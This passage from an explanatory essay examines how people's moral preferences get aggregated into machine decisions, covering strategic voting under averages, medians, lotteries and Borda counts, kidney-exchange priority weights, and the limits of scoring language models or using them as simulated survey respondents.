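Suppose that 70% of people care only about the number of lives saved and 30% care only about sparing pedestrians. If everyone answers truthfully, the minority wins 26% of contested cases, as in the table. The majority can instead report a weight of 0.90 for lives and −0.43 for pedestrians, as though it wanted pedestrians to die. In the average, the majority contributes −0.30 to the pedestrian weight (70% of −0.43), which cancels the minority's 0.30. The average then depends only on lives, so the minority loses every contested case. The minority cannot respond by exaggerating,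 because it has already put all its weight on pedestrians.

These reports are an equilibrium, in which neither group can do better by changing its answers alone. Feffer and colleagues showed that the majority wins every contested case in any such equilibrium. However, no equilibrium exists if the groups' true weights are about 155° or more apart with a minority of 30%, or about 125° or more apart with a minority of 45%. One group then always has a reason to change its answers again, so the outcome depends on which group changes its answers last.

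Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group need not conspire if each person knows the direction of the average and the size of each group. If a government programmed cars according to a survey and published interim results, respondents would learn the direction of the average.

### Medians, lotteries and point counts

Medians are harder to manipulate than averages. Feffer and colleagues discuss taking the median of the reported weights separately for each feature. Nobody can gain by misreporting alone, although a group acting together can. But if the population consists of two uniform groups, the median is the majority's weight. For the five respondents, the medians are 2 for youth and 1 for being a passenger, so the car would follow the preferences of the three who put age first, and the minority would lose all three contested pairs.

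Another approach, known as randomised dictatorship, is for the machine to adopt the preferences of one person chosen at random. People have no reason to lie, because their answers matter only if they are chosen, and then they want the machine to follow their true preferences. On average, each group wins contested cases in proportion to its size.

A lottery has clear drawbacks for cars. If a single lottery sets the rule for all cars, there is a 40% chance that the minority's rule will govern every accident. If each accident has its own lottery, two identical accidents may end differently. In the four dilemmas that set passengers against pedestrians, a separate lottery each time would match respondents' choices 64% of the time on average, compared with 70% for the majority's rule. Feffer and colleagues cite economists who found such methods unattractive because they leave too much to chance,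 and who doubted whether one person's preferences should settle momentous decisions.

They also describe a project in which volunteers at a nonprofit organisation compared options in pairs and the resulting algorithm combined their preferences by a Borda count. For the five respondents, a Borda count over the four kinds of people ranks young pedestrians first, then young passengers, old pedestrians and old passengers, the same ranking as the first set of average weights produced. Borda counts do not necessarily prevent strategic answers either. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula can reconcile people with conflicting values, and suggest giving them ways to debate the conflict.

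### Weights for kidney patients

Computers already make such choices in kidney exchange. Some patients have a relative who would donate a kidney but is not a match. An exchange program finds sets of patients whose donors can give to one another's relatives. Several sets may allow the same number of transplants, so the program needs a way to choose between them.

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between pairs of patients and turned the answers into priority weights. According to Feffer and colleagues, the algorithm uses these weights to help break ties. This is a more modest use of public opinion than using it to program a car. If the algorithm uses the weights only to choose between sets with the same number of transplants, they cannot reduce the number of people who get a kidney.

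One common way to turn paired choices into weights is to set the ratio of two patients' weights equal to the odds that respondents choose one over the other. If 90% choose a patient of type X over one of type Y, X gets nine times Y's weight. This could happen even if nearly everyone preferred X only slightly and nobody thought X's claim was nine times as strong, but the algorithm uses the ratio as if it measured how much more X matters.

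The size of a patient's weight matters because an exchange program adds up the weights of all the patients in a set. Suppose patient type X has a weight of 9, Y has 1 and Z has 4. The program would choose a set with one X and one Y (total weight 10) over a set with two Zs (total weight 8). But respondents who only compared individual patients never said which pair they would rather save.

### Scoring language models against human averages

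Takemoto (2024), Ahmad and Takemoto (2025), and a multilingual study of trolley problems by Jin and colleagues compared language models' moral choices with people's. In such comparisons, researchers give a model dilemmas, calculate its AMCEs as they would for human respondents, and measure their distance from the human AMCEs. One natural measure is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A small distance may look like evidence that a model shares human values.

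The five respondents show why it may not be. Their AMCEs are 0.40 for youth and −0.05 for being a passenger. The table compares these with the AMCEs of four machines that could take the same survey. The last column shows how often each machine makes the same choice as a respondent in the four dilemmas between passengers and pedestrians.

| Machine | AMCE of youth | AMCE of passengers | Distance from the human AMCEs | Respondents who follow this rule | Matching choices |
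|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a randomly chosen respondent each time | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0 | None | 64% |
| Spares the young, then pedestrians | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.22 | None | 60% |
| Spares the young, then passengers | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.32 | Three | 70% |
| Spares pedestrians, then the young | 0.25 | −0.50 | 0.47 | Two | 55% |

The machines with the perfect score and the second-best score both follow rules that no respondent holds. In cases where the two groups disagree, the machine with the perfect score would give the same answer twice only 52% of the time, while each respondent always repeats their answer. The majority's rule matches people's choices most often but scores third.

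Measuring a model's distance from the human average also gives equal weight to deviations in either direction. The human AMCE for sparing humans over pets is 0.58. A model that always spared the humans would have an AMCE of 1, and a model that let them die in 42% of dilemmas would have an AMCE of 0.16. Both are 0.42 from the human figure, but many people would consider the first model better than the human average and the second alarming. The average also includes careless clicks and choices that other factors decided, so it is a doubtful target even for people who agree with its direction.

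A fair comparison also requires showing the model the same mix of dilemmas that people saw. Adding dilemmas with similar groups on both sides would halve the human AMCE for age. If researchers tested a model on that mix and compared it with the published figure, a model that chose exactly as people do would appear to be off by about 0.25 on age.

Comparing a model's choices directly with people's choices would be more informative than comparing average effects. Researchers could give the model dilemmas that many people have answered and report, for each one, how many of them made the same choice as the model. Asking the model each question several times would show whether it answers consistently or varies at random. The level of agreement would still depend on who took the survey and which answers it offered.

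### Language models as stand-ins for respondents

Some researchers hope to save money by using language models in place of human respondents. Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, using six published political conjoint studies on topics such as immigration, housing and climate agreements. The studies contain 13 experimental set-ups, none of which involves moral dilemmas like the Moral Machine's.

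The researchers simulated each original respondent by giving a language model that person's demographic description and the same pairs of profiles the person had seen. They used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.2, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then compared the simulated answers with the real ones at several levels of detail.

| What Hung and colleagues compared | Result |
|---|---|
| How often respondents chose profiles with each level | Close to the human figures for all five models in all 13 set-ups |
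| Direction of the AMCEs | Usually matched for about 70% of levels or more |
| Size of the AMCEs | Often wrong, with few estimates inside the human margins of error |
| Effects within subgroups | Less reliable than the overall effects |
| Individual choices | No model reached the required accuracy in any study tested |

The typical difference between simulated and human AMCEs often exceeded 0.05, the median size of an AMCE in 15 highly cited conjoint experiments. In the study of climate agreements, the simulated effects mostly had the same sign as the human effects but differed greatly in size.

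The test of individual choices required a score of 0.7, where 1 means that the simulation reproduced every choice. That standard was demanding but reachable, because at the error rate that Clayton and colleagues estimated from repeated questions, a simulation based on everyone's true preferences would match about 87% of the recorded answers.

A simulation can match survey averages while predicting individuals poorly, as the earlier example of single-issue respondents and identical weighers showed. Hung and colleagues suggest that language models tend to reduce varied opinions to the most common response. A public simulated this way could reproduce how often people choose skilled immigrants but miss how individuals trade skill against country of origin. It would be of little use for estimating how many people hold a preference, because that depends on the differences between people that the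 simulation removes.

For many estimates, the results also varied between models by more than the usual sampling error. Changing the setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers made little difference. No model was best across all the studies and measures, so researchers could not pick a reliable one in advance.

Hung and colleagues deliberately used affordable models rather than the most advanced ones, and they did not test models that reason at length before answering. Newer models might do better. However, all six studies were already public, so the models may have learned some of the findings from their training text. Hung and colleagues therefore regard the agreement on averages as an upper bound, and they propose running simulations before the human results are published. The Moral Machine's results have also been public since 2018, so a language model may reproduce its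 averages because they were in its training text, and still choose differently in dilemmas that the website never showed.
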